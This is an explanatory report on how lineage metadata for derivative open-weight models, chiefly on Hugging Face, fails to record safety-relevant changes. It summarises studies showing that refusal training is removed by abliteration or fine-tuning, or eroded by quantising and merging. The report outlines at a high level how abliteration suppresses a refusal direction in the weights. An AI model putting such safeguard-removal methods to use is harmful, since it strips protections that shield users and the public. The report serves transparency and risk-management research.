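# Recording safety-relevant changes in the lineage metadata of derivative AI models

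## Derivative models and the records that travel with them

A derivative model is an AI model made from the weights of an existing one. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, change how it behaves and publish the result under a new name, often with some record of its origin. That record typically consists of the original model's name and perhaps a word for the type of change. Whether someone has changed how the model handles harmful requests is separate information, and it may well matter more to people who build on the model.

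### Open weights, parents and derivatives

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "open-weight" for most downloadable models because their developers release the weights but not the training code or data. People often call these models "open source". With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users reach the model through an app or programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and repair or withdraw the model.

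Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A hosting site can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies survive on other sites and private disks. Open weights also let people adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines so that sensitive data stays there. Most derivatives presumably exist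 for such reasons.

The model that a derivative starts from is its parent, which Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, calls the base model. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, counted 3,265,679 models on the site on 23 November 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the family trees of such models by comparing their metadata and documentation. It found that two derivatives of one parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. The study did not compare behaviour, but its finding is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's traits from its parent's name.

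Four kinds of derivation are common. Fine-tuning trains a model further on additional data, for instance on legal documents so that it drafts contracts better, and produces a complete new set of weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works together with the parent model, whose weights do not change. The publisher can distribute the adapter alone, in a much smaller file than the model, and the user loads both.

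A merge combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, such as averaging, usually without further training. It has several parents, and nobody can infer its behaviour from any one of them. Quantising a model stores its weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware but loses some accuracy. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put quantised versions for users with limited computing power in a separate repository and link them to the original.

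These are also the four relations that a publisher can declare on the site, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*. *Model Tree*, a page from another model registry, OpenCSG, lists the same four. A person can also edit weights directly, without training, but Hugging Face's list has no separate entry for that.

One person may fine-tune a model, another merge it with others, and a third quantise the merged model. They need not know each other. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often result from many stages of modification and redistribution, in more than one jurisdiction, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. Redistribution here means republishing a model in another format, under another account or in another registry, without intentionally changing its behaviour. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues,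 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the users, organisations whose business is quantising, adapting and repackaging other people's models. A user may well have dealt only with one of these intermediaries and never visited the original developer's page.

### Refusal training and its removal

Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of it dangerous. Developers can try to filter out the worst before training starts, but they also train the finished model to decline certain requests. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train the model towards answers that raters prefer. In adversarial training, developers write attacks that draw out harmful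 answers, then train the model to refuse requests of that type. A model trained with either method should refuse, for example, to help build a weapon.

Refusal training does not necessarily remove a model's knowledge. Developers use it on models that may have dangerous knowledge, and it gives them a tendency to decline requests. That tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who has the weights can remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate filtering the training data among the most durable defences available, because a later user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. But Casper and colleagues read the current evidence as showing that filtering is durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and less so for simpler tendencies, in which they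 include refusing harmful requests.

Developers of closed models can also filter the model's inputs and outputs and suspend accounts. A person running open weights at home can leave the filters off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this, together with arbitrary tampering, as a fundamental difficulty in managing open-weight models. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives later changes to the model.

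A developer's safety training often does not survive in a derivative model. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 report that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that a malicious user can undo earlier safety training by training the model again. Refusal removal is a deliberate change of this kind, in which somebody alters the weights so that the model stops declining harmful requests. The change is permanent and is passed on whenever the file is copied. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that tricks a model into answering. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals as before.

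One skilled team can change a model and republish it, and ordinary users can then download and run the result, as Tse and colleagues point out. This weakens the partial reassurance Bengio and colleagues offer that most users could not, or would not, make the change themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

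Some people remove refusals without meaning harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to tamper with their own models before release to find the worst that a later user could extract from them, and outside testers have the same need. People can also erode refusals without intending or noticing it, by fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data. A safety-relevant change is therefore any change that alters how a model handles harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended it, and refusal removal is the clearest case.

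Researchers are working on models that resist such changes, though Bengio and colleagues regard the real-world effectiveness of these techniques as a key gap in the evidence. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. They found an evaluation of tampering for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and no mention of techniques for tracing a model after release. Developers may do work that they don't document.

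### The records

Lineage metadata consists of machine-readable statements about which models a model was made from, and how. On Hugging Face, the main item is the `base_model` field, where the publisher enters the identifier of the parent model, or of several parents for a merge. The site uses this field to display the parent on the model's page and to let visitors search for a given model's descendants. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on verifying parentage from model weights, describes the field as optional, unverified and frequently absent.

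A model card is a document that a publisher releases with a model to describe its origin, uses, limits and test results. On Hugging Face it is a text file with a block of structured metadata at the top and free prose below. A publisher can explain in the prose that the model no longer refuses requests, but a program that reads only the metadata will miss it. A publisher can also omit the card, because Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends cards but does not require them.

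The other two records come from software security. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies in other countries, describes it as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". Components have subcomponents, which have their own subcomponents. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation with good SBOMs can search for every product that contains that component.

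An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the list to models, datasets and their properties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) cites CISA's 2023 remark that AI is software, so models and the data they depend on belong in an SBOM too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which uses the term "SBOM for AI", has since agreed on a voluntary list of minimum contents. The list includes lineage in the description of each model, and the group gives the example of information about the predecessor that was fine-tuned. The purpose is again largely defensive; ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the French cybersecurity agency, mentions faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches.

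A parent's name is useful for that purpose because flaws tend to pass down. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its vulnerabilities. Safeguards pass down less reliably, so someone who knows that a model descends from X has good reason to worry about X's known defects but much less reason to rely on X's refusals. A publisher can fill in the lineage fields completely and truthfully with "made from X" without disclosing that the new model no longer refuses what X refused. The question is whether the records should also include this loss of refusals, and if so where.

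### An example: models A to G

The chain below is invented, but each step in it is a routine one.

| Item | How it comes about | What an accurate lineage entry would contain |
|---|---|---|
| A | A developer trains a model, including to refuse harmful requests, and publishes the weights | No parent |
| B | Someone removes A's refusals and publishes the result | Parent: A; relation: fine-tune |
| C | A second person merges B with D, an ordinary model | Parents: B and D; relation: merge |
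| E | A third person quantises C | Parent: C; relation: quantised |
| F | Someone uploads the same file as E to another registry | Source: E |
| G | A company builds an application on F | Component: F |

Suppose G is a homework helper for schools. The company picks F because it runs on cheap hardware and performs well on ordinary questions, where B, C and E may all look much like A. If the company's staff follow the entries up to A, a reputable model, they will find the developer's test results for refusals on its card. Every entry in the right-hand column is true, but none shows that the refusals were lost at B. B's publisher may have said so on B's page, but that page is three steps above F, and the staff would have to know to look there.

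Casper and colleagues give two questions that anyone tracing an open-weight model needs to answer: "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" The builder of G would want both answers, and the second in some detail. Knowing that somebody deliberately removed the refusals at B would help, since A's published safety results stopped applying there. Knowing how F itself behaves would help more. The second person's merge of B with D may have restored some refusals, but the builder cannot tell from the ancestry alone. For that the builder needs a compliance rate, the share of a set of unsafe requests that a model answers instead of refusing, along with who measured it, which requests they used and the exact file they tested. A result for E would serve equally well if the builder could confirm that the files for E and F are identical.

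The company decides what to do with the answers. For a homework helper, it would probably choose another model, or add its own filters and retest the whole application. A company testing content filters might want F because it answers everything, and would need the same information to be sure that it does.

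## Which changes matter for safety, and how much they alter behaviour

The company building G needs to know both how people changed the model and how it now behaves. The two are easy to confuse because publishers often describe a change by its intended effect. The table sorts common changes by their purpose and by how they tend to affect refusals.

| Change | Usual purpose | Effect on refusals of harmful requests |
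|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | To make the model answer everything | A large fall, whose size varies between models |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | To improve a skill or style | Anything from no change to a near-total loss |
| Quantising | To run the model on cheaper hardware | Often little change, sometimes a large fall or a rise |
| Merging | To combine the strengths of several models | Depends on the parents and the merging method |
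| Safety fine-tuning | To make the model resist more attacks | A rise, often with more refusals of harmless requests |
| Removing political censorship or excessive refusals | To get answers to legitimate questions | None intended, so it needs testing |

### Deliberate refusal removal

The two main ways to remove refusals are fine-tuning and abliteration. Fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which Llama 2 and Mixtral models refused unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. Abliteration needs no training. Someone compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two differ, and edits the weights to suppress that direction.

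*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed the models that people publish after such changes. It searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or model cards contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterat", "jailbreak" or "unfilter". After removing duplicates and models that do not generate text, it had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by the cutoff of 9 September 2025. The search relied on publishers' own words, so it missed models whose publishers removed refusals without saying so. It also included the keyword "roleplay", which a publisher might use for a model that refuses as much as its parent. The total therefore counts models by how publishers described them, and nobody tested most of them.

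Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, along with five unmodified models for comparison. A script selected the 20 by searching for large, recent models from different families that could run on local hardware. Each model received 50 unsafe prompts, which DeepSeek R1 had drafted and Sokhansanj had edited. Sokhansanj avoided the standard test sets because people may have used those prompts to train models not to refuse. All but three of the 50 prompts were plain requests without jailbreak wording.

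OpenAI's GPT-5 then graded the answers. Full and partial help both counted as compliance, while errors and nonsense counted as refusals. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5's grades for whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own labels 99.7% of the time. Sokhansanj also tried Llama 3.3 70B as a grader, but its grades matched the labels only 68.3% of the time, so a different grader could have produced quite different results.

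The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%, with standard deviations of 12.0 and 11.4 percentage points. Among the unmodified models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of requests and the other four with 18% or fewer. The most compliant modified model complied with nearly every request, while modified Llama models were among the least compliant of the 20. Size did not predict compliance, and a model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. Compliance with harmful instructions, such as to write a phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, but compliance with requests for biased content rose much less.

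The gap of about 61 points is between two groups of models. It does not show the effect of any one modification, because most of the 20 had a parent that was not among the five. Still, a gap that size is hard to explain without the modifications, and a separate test on a different subject suggests the same. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot benchmark in which 27 models received requests for help with terrorism. Two of them, whose safety training had been deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

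### Accidental loss through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it to. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) traces this finding to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, "Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!", which showed that fine-tuning on a dataset with no harmful content can make a model less safe. Later researchers have mostly studied how often this happens and with what data.

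In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 derivatives of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, by training on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general or programming instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical questions. They trained 120 of the derivatives as adapters, on 1,600 examples each, and fine-tuned the other 18 in full. They then gave every derivative 288 harmful requests and had two language models judge the answers.

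In 84 of the 138 derivatives, the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows some of the results, with the number of derivatives in brackets.

| Parent and type of training | Parent's compliance rate | Derivatives that rose by 10 points or more | Other derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% (9) | none |
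| Ministral-8B, adapter | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B, adapter | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| Qwen3-32B, adapter | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |

The choice of data explains much of the difference. Excluding one model with a different architecture, every adapter trained on Alpaca raised the compliance rate by more than 10 points, with a median rise of 22. The maths and medical data mostly had little effect on refusals, but the maths data raised the compliance rate of one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. The random seed also matters. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the seed, and the compliance rates of the three runs differed by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. The result therefore can't be predicted exactly from the parent, the data and the other training settings.

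In the same study, the team trained a simple classifier on each parent's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the derivatives. At the end of the request, the classifier worked as well on all 138 derivatives as it had on their parents, including the Ministral derivative that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last step before the answer begins, the internal activity for harmful and harmless requests had become more similar, especially in derivatives whose refusals had weakened more. The derivatives still held the information that a request was harmful, but it led to a refusal less often.

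Other results seem to conflict with the finding that medical data is mostly safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that an adapter trained on MedQA left Llama-3.1-8B answering 33 to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test set. Cao and colleagues found no more than 1.4% with the same parent model and dataset. The tests only partly overlapped, and differences in training may explain the rest of the gap. Very small datasets can also weaken safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples let more than 52% of harmful requests succeed, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with safety training.

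Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a more reassuring result in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and science questions, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then declined. By the last pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as their parents, and the 4-billion-parameter model was safer than its parent. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average. Developers would probably publish the version from the last pass, since it usually scored best on the task.

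This partly agrees with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose maths and medical data also did little damage in most models. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions replied to unsafe requests with single letters, many of which the automated judge marked as unsafe. A rise in measured harm may therefore mean that a model has become incoherent. Language can also matter, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends that developers repeat safety tests in every language the model will serve, including those absent from the new training data.

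### Quantising and merging

Quantising is supposed to leave a model's behaviour alone, but it can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests even when its ordinary answers are still good. People who quantise a model often check only the quality of its answers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured both quality and refusals in 51 combinations of six small models and different levels of precision. In ten combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while quality held up or nearly did. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B made with GPTQ, even though its main quality score went up.

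The quantisation method made a large difference. Seven of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, another common 4-bit method, were among the ten. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on home computers, changed refusals by less than 3 points in each of the six models. Kadadekar used language models as judges and tested no model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why such studies disagree. The main tests, which were preregistered, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at spotting harm.

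By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to produce harmful text, but only when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for it. Its rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the automated judge, and by more according to human labels. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These moved compliance up or down by a few points, but the average change was close to zero. Halving or doubling the real errors changed the effect roughly in proportion. The effect depended on the particular pattern of rounding, so neither the number of bits nor a small loss of general ability predicts how behaviour will change. Kadadekar tested a 4-bit copy of the same Llama-3.2-3B, made with AWQ, on plain harmful requests, and it refused 23 points less than the original. The label "Llama-3.2-3B,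 4-bit" would fit both that copy and Kaya's more cautious one.

Kaya also reports that an 8-bit copy changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts while the overall rate barely moved. This is one reason a reliable comparison needs many prompts rather than single answers.

Merging is even less predictable, because the parents may handle harmful requests differently. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one derivative of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. The first refused 88.0% of jailbreak prompts and the second refused 0.8%, though a model that replies with a grade isn't necessarily helping anyone. The researchers merged the two in equal parts by four methods, and all four merged models refused between 81% and 85% of jailbreak prompts, far above the midpoint between their parents.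 The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training, and those larger changes dominated.

When the team cut the refusal training to the same number of examples as the grading training, a merge made with one method refused 69.2% of jailbreak prompts, while a merge made with another method refused 29.2%. Both used the same two parents in the same proportions. The test covered only one small model and one pair of derivatives, but it shows that knowing all of a merge's parents isn't enough to predict how it behaves.

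Some people merge a chat model with its earlier version, from before it was trained to follow instructions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that this lowered scores on a test of toxic output and hardly changed scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the earlier version is already public. This is reasonable for the public as a whole, but it applies less to a user who picked the merge expecting the chat model's safeguards.

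### Stronger safeguards and disputed refusals

A change that strengthens safeguards is also safety-relevant. In Choudhary and colleagues' study, refusal training raised refusals of jailbreak prompts from 28.7% to 88.0%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 92.9% to 73.8%. A school or a clinic might care more about that drop. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that safety training can also make answers worse in ways that counting refusals does not detect.

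Developers can also protect refusals while training for something else. RefusalGuard describes a method that preserves the internal patterns behind refusals during fine-tuning but slightly reduces performance on the new task. Lost in Refusal suggests mixing some of the parent model's refusals into the training data, then checking how many harmless requests the new model has started refusing. If records covered only lost safeguards, the publisher of such a model could not record that the model had kept or improved its safeguards.

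Many users want fewer refusals for reasons unrelated to harm. A model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the wording looks violent, or refuse to discuss political topics that its developer's government considers sensitive. The AI company Perplexity made R1-1776 to remove political censorship from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

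Whether higher compliance counts as a safety-relevant change depends on which requests one considers harmful. Sokhansanj's 50 unsafe prompts include several based on Chinese regulations, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Writing that poem raises a model's compliance rate just as explaining how to make methamphetamine does, so readers can't tell the two apart from a single rate. Separate rates for dangerous requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and political questions would be far more useful, and would let readers apply their own view of what a model should refuse.

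### Method, intent and measured effect

A label on a derivative model may give the method, such as "adapter" or "4-bit"; the intent, such as "uncensored" or "medical assistant"; or a measured effect, such as the share of a named set of requests that the model answered. A reader who knows one of these cannot infer the others from it.

Two of Cao and colleagues' derivatives show how the method can mislead. Both are adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,600 harmless examples with the same settings. When asked how to rob a bank, the parent and the adapter trained on maths problems refuse, but the adapter trained on Alpaca starts listing steps, beginning with research into the bank's security. If the team published both adapters on Hugging Face, they could truthfully enter the same parent and relation for each.

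R1-1776 shows that the intent behind a change can also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Perplexity set out to remove political censorship and found none left when it tested the model on a fixed set of questions. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched the 70-billion-parameter version for topics it refused to discuss. The censorship seemed to be gone at full precision, but an 8-bit copy again refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Someone who chose that copy for its stated purpose would have been wrong about what it does, and a test result for the full-precision file would not have revealed the problem.

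## What Hugging Face's lineage fields record and what they omit

Hugging Face gives publishers a dedicated field for the method they used to make a derivative model. Publishers have to use general-purpose fields or prose to record the intent behind a change and its measured effect on refusals. The fields matter because search filters and other software read them.

### The metadata block and the model tree

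A model card's metadata block is at the top of the README.md file, between two lines of three dashes. Publishers write it in YAML, a simple format in which each entry gives a field's name and value. They can type the block by hand or fill in a form on the website, although the form does not support every field. Many software libraries also add metadata automatically when someone uploads a model.

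Two fields describe parentage. The `base_model` field identifies each parent by account name and repository name, such as `HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`. In the optional `base_model_relation` field, the publisher can declare the relation as `finetune`, `adapter`, `merge` or `quantized`. If the publisher leaves it out, the site infers the relation. Hugging Face doesn't explain how in its model-card documentation, though a list of several parents is an obvious sign of a merge.

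The site uses this information to draw a "model tree" on the model's page, with links to the parent and to derivatives of each type. The relation also appears in the model's tags. In the records that Laufer and colleagues collected for 1.86 million models, a fine-tuned model has a tag that begins `base_model:finetune:` and ends with the parent's identifier. A dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) has 11 values for the relation instead of the four, so either some publishers typed their own or the researchers added categories.

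Since May 2026, the declared relation has also affected which models people find. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) announced a switch that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version from search results. Another filter lists only models with a chosen relation, such as quantised models. A derivative whose publisher left `base_model` empty presumably still appears in the "base only" results, alongside models trained from scratch.

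### Model B's entry

In the invented chain of models A to G, B is the model whose publisher removed A's refusals. A complete and truthful block for B could look like this:

```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
language:
  - en
library_name: transformers
pipeline_tag: text-generation
base_model: developer-a/model-a
base_model_relation: finetune
---
```

If someone else fine-tuned A to draft contracts, their block could be identical to B's. They might add a `datasets` line naming a collection of contracts, from which readers could infer something about the model's purpose. B's publisher could likewise name a collection of harmful requests and answers. But if the publisher used abliteration, which edits the weights without training, there is no training dataset to name, and `finetune` is only the closest of the four values.

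None of the values describes a change in behaviour. A value such as "refusals removed" would not fit easily into the same field, because a publisher who removed refusals by fine-tuning or with an adapter would need to enter two values, one for the method and one for the change in behaviour.

The parent's identifier is also imprecise because it names a repository, whose files can change. Hugging Face keeps earlier states of a repository as numbered revisions. *New CLI commands*, a set of release notes for its command-line tool, describes an option for listing a repository's files at a chosen revision. The `base_model` field has no place for a revision number. Suppose B's publisher downloads A in March and A's developer uploads a version with stronger refusals in June. B's entry does not change, so anyone who compares B with the current A is using a version that B did not come from. The `new_version`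 field, which lets a publisher direct visitors to a newer model, also takes only a repository's identifier.

Uploaders supply everything in the block themselves, and they make honest mistakes. In *docs*, a published correction to the card of one of their Lemma models, Snider and Virgil changed the relation from `quantized` to `finetune`. Their note says the family began as a "namespace fork" of Google's Gemma 4 under one of the publishers' accounts. They then merged something they call LEK into the weights, published the result under another account, and made quantised versions from it. They explain that the old entry was wrong because "LEK merging is a finetune, not a quant".

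The error is understandable because three of the four values sound plausible. The repository holds files in GGUF, a format often used for quantised models, and the publishers themselves call the change "merging". They also list the "namespace fork" as a fine-tune, though it sounds like a plain copy, for which the site has no value. Until the correction, a visitor would have taken the model for a lower-precision copy of its parent, when the publishers had changed it in another way. The publishers say they corrected the entry because of how the model tree displays and ranks the family. The corrected entry still doesn't show what LEK does to the model's answers.

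A parent's name sometimes happens to include the missing information. If B's publisher called the repository `someone/model-a-abliterated`, that name would appear in the list of parents for C, the merge of B and D, and would warn an attentive reader. The entry for E, the quantised copy of C, would list only C, so a reader of E's page would have to look up C's parents to find the word "abliterated".

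### Tags, warnings and test results

Publishers can add any tag to the block, so B's publisher could write `abliterated` or `uncensored`, as many publishers of such models do. Visitors can search for these tags, which makes them the most useful signal of a deliberate change that the site now offers. However, the vocabulary is informal. "Abliterated" refers to a method, "uncensored" to an intent, and "heretic" to Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. Someone who filters out one of these tags will still find models that carry only the others. The tags also apply to only one repository, so C's publisher would have to add them again, and might reasonably hesitate if the merge had restored some refusals.

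A tag such as "abliterated" cannot show how far a model's refusals have been reduced. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an abliterated version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose creator claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The same article reports a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. The tag would fit in both cases, although the results come from different tests and probably from different modified copies.

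If a publisher adds the `not-for-all-audiences` tag, the site warns visitors that the repository "may contain potentially harmful and sensitive information", and they must click through the warning to read the card. Hugging Face created the tag so that people would not come across violent and sexual content they had not asked for, though it could easily be mistaken for a label for models without refusals. In *Add "Not for all audiences" (NFAA, similar to NSFW) tag to model*, a staff member, lunarflu, compared it to NSFW, the common internet label for material unsuitable for work.

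A model trained to write erotic fiction might deserve the not-for-all-audiences tag and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. B might produce nothing sexual unless asked, so its publisher might see no reason to add the tag. Other users can propose it, as Impulse2000 did for one model in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*. The message appears on a web page, so a company that downloads its models with a script may never see it.

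The evaluation results section of the block is the best existing place to record a measured effect. Hugging Face's example lists the task, the test dataset, the name and value of the score, and the source of the result. The score in the example is 64.59, for the model Yi-34B on a set of reasoning questions. The site displays such entries on the model's page and has since introduced a simpler format. B's publisher could use the same structure to report the compliance rate on a named set of unsafe requests, with a link to whoever measured it.

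People who remove refusals on purpose often advertise the fact, as the creator of the GLM-5.3 version did. Someone who weakened refusals by accident has probably not run the test, and so may not know there is a change to record. Hugging Face advises publishers of quantised models to document differences in performance, but Kadadekar found cases in which refusals fell sharply while ordinary quality held up, so a publisher could follow this advice and miss the change.

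### How many models carry such tags

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The tool Heretic probably accounts for part of the growth, since it needs only two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. Hugging Face had more than 3 million models by September (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so roughly one in 500 carried such a tag.

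A count based on tags includes only models whose publishers chose to tag them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) tried to find the uncensored models that such a count leaves out. The researchers built a graph of 17,104 language models on Hugging Face, linked by relations such as copying, fine-tuning, merging and shared training data. They started with 1,218 models and 89 datasets already labelled as uncensored, and 82 datasets labelled as censored, then trained a program to spread the labels through the graph. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored, which suggests few false positives but does not show how many uncensored models the program missed.

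The graph covers only a small part of the site, so the result does not mean that two thirds of the site's models are uncensored. Sokhansanj's search of names, tags and cards found 8,608 repositories in September 2025, even though it used broad keywords. The graph method found about 3,000 more at around the same time. The two studies define their target differently, but the gap is consistent with there being many models whose publishers do not mention the change.

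Hugging Face's content rules do not settle whether the site may host models with their safeguards removed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) quotes a ban on content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean it was designed to do this. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Other models advertised for attacks stayed up, and the company did not respond to questions about the difference. If the name prompted the removal, other publishers may learn to describe their models less frankly.

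Hugging Face's recent changes have not filled the gap. ConductAtlas, which monitors platforms' terms, had recorded no change to the content policy by its last capture on 21 October 2026, when the policy was still dated April 2025. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for late May and June lists filters, service accounts and a new way to publish from automated systems, but no field for behavioural changes. A July edit to the model-card documentation only rearranged a menu, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* (2026). In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer.

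### How many models name a parent

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) provides the most complete count. It covers the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face as of 8 August 2025. The metadata listed a parent model for 568,496 of them (29.6%) and a training dataset for 136,890 (7.1%).

The remaining 70.4% is not an error rate, because publishers correctly leave the field empty for models trained from scratch, which have no parent. Calculating how often publishers omit a parent would require knowing how many of the site's models are derivatives. That number can't be determined from the metadata, because an undeclared derivative looks the same as a model with no parent. Researchers can recover some missing parents by comparing weights, but they need the model files to do so.

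Many models have no card in which to name a parent. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the models in their collection, which dates from about the same time as Jewitt and colleagues' count. Combining the two suggests that around 45% of models with a card name a parent. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on the site, finds parent information for 37.95% of the models it covers (336,632 with and 550,293 without). It covers fewer than half as many models as Jewitt and colleagues do, so the difference between its 37.95% and their 29.6% is weak evidence of whether publishers are getting better or worse at naming parents. All of these counts are out of date, because the site has since passed 3 million models.

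A filled-in field may still be hard to use. Jewitt and colleagues collected the names of training datasets from the cards of models with at least one "like" and the cards of those models' ancestors. They found 12,514 distinct names but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face. Publishers often left out the name of the account that owned the dataset, so a program following links automatically could not be sure which dataset they meant, though a person might be able to guess.

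### From parent to child

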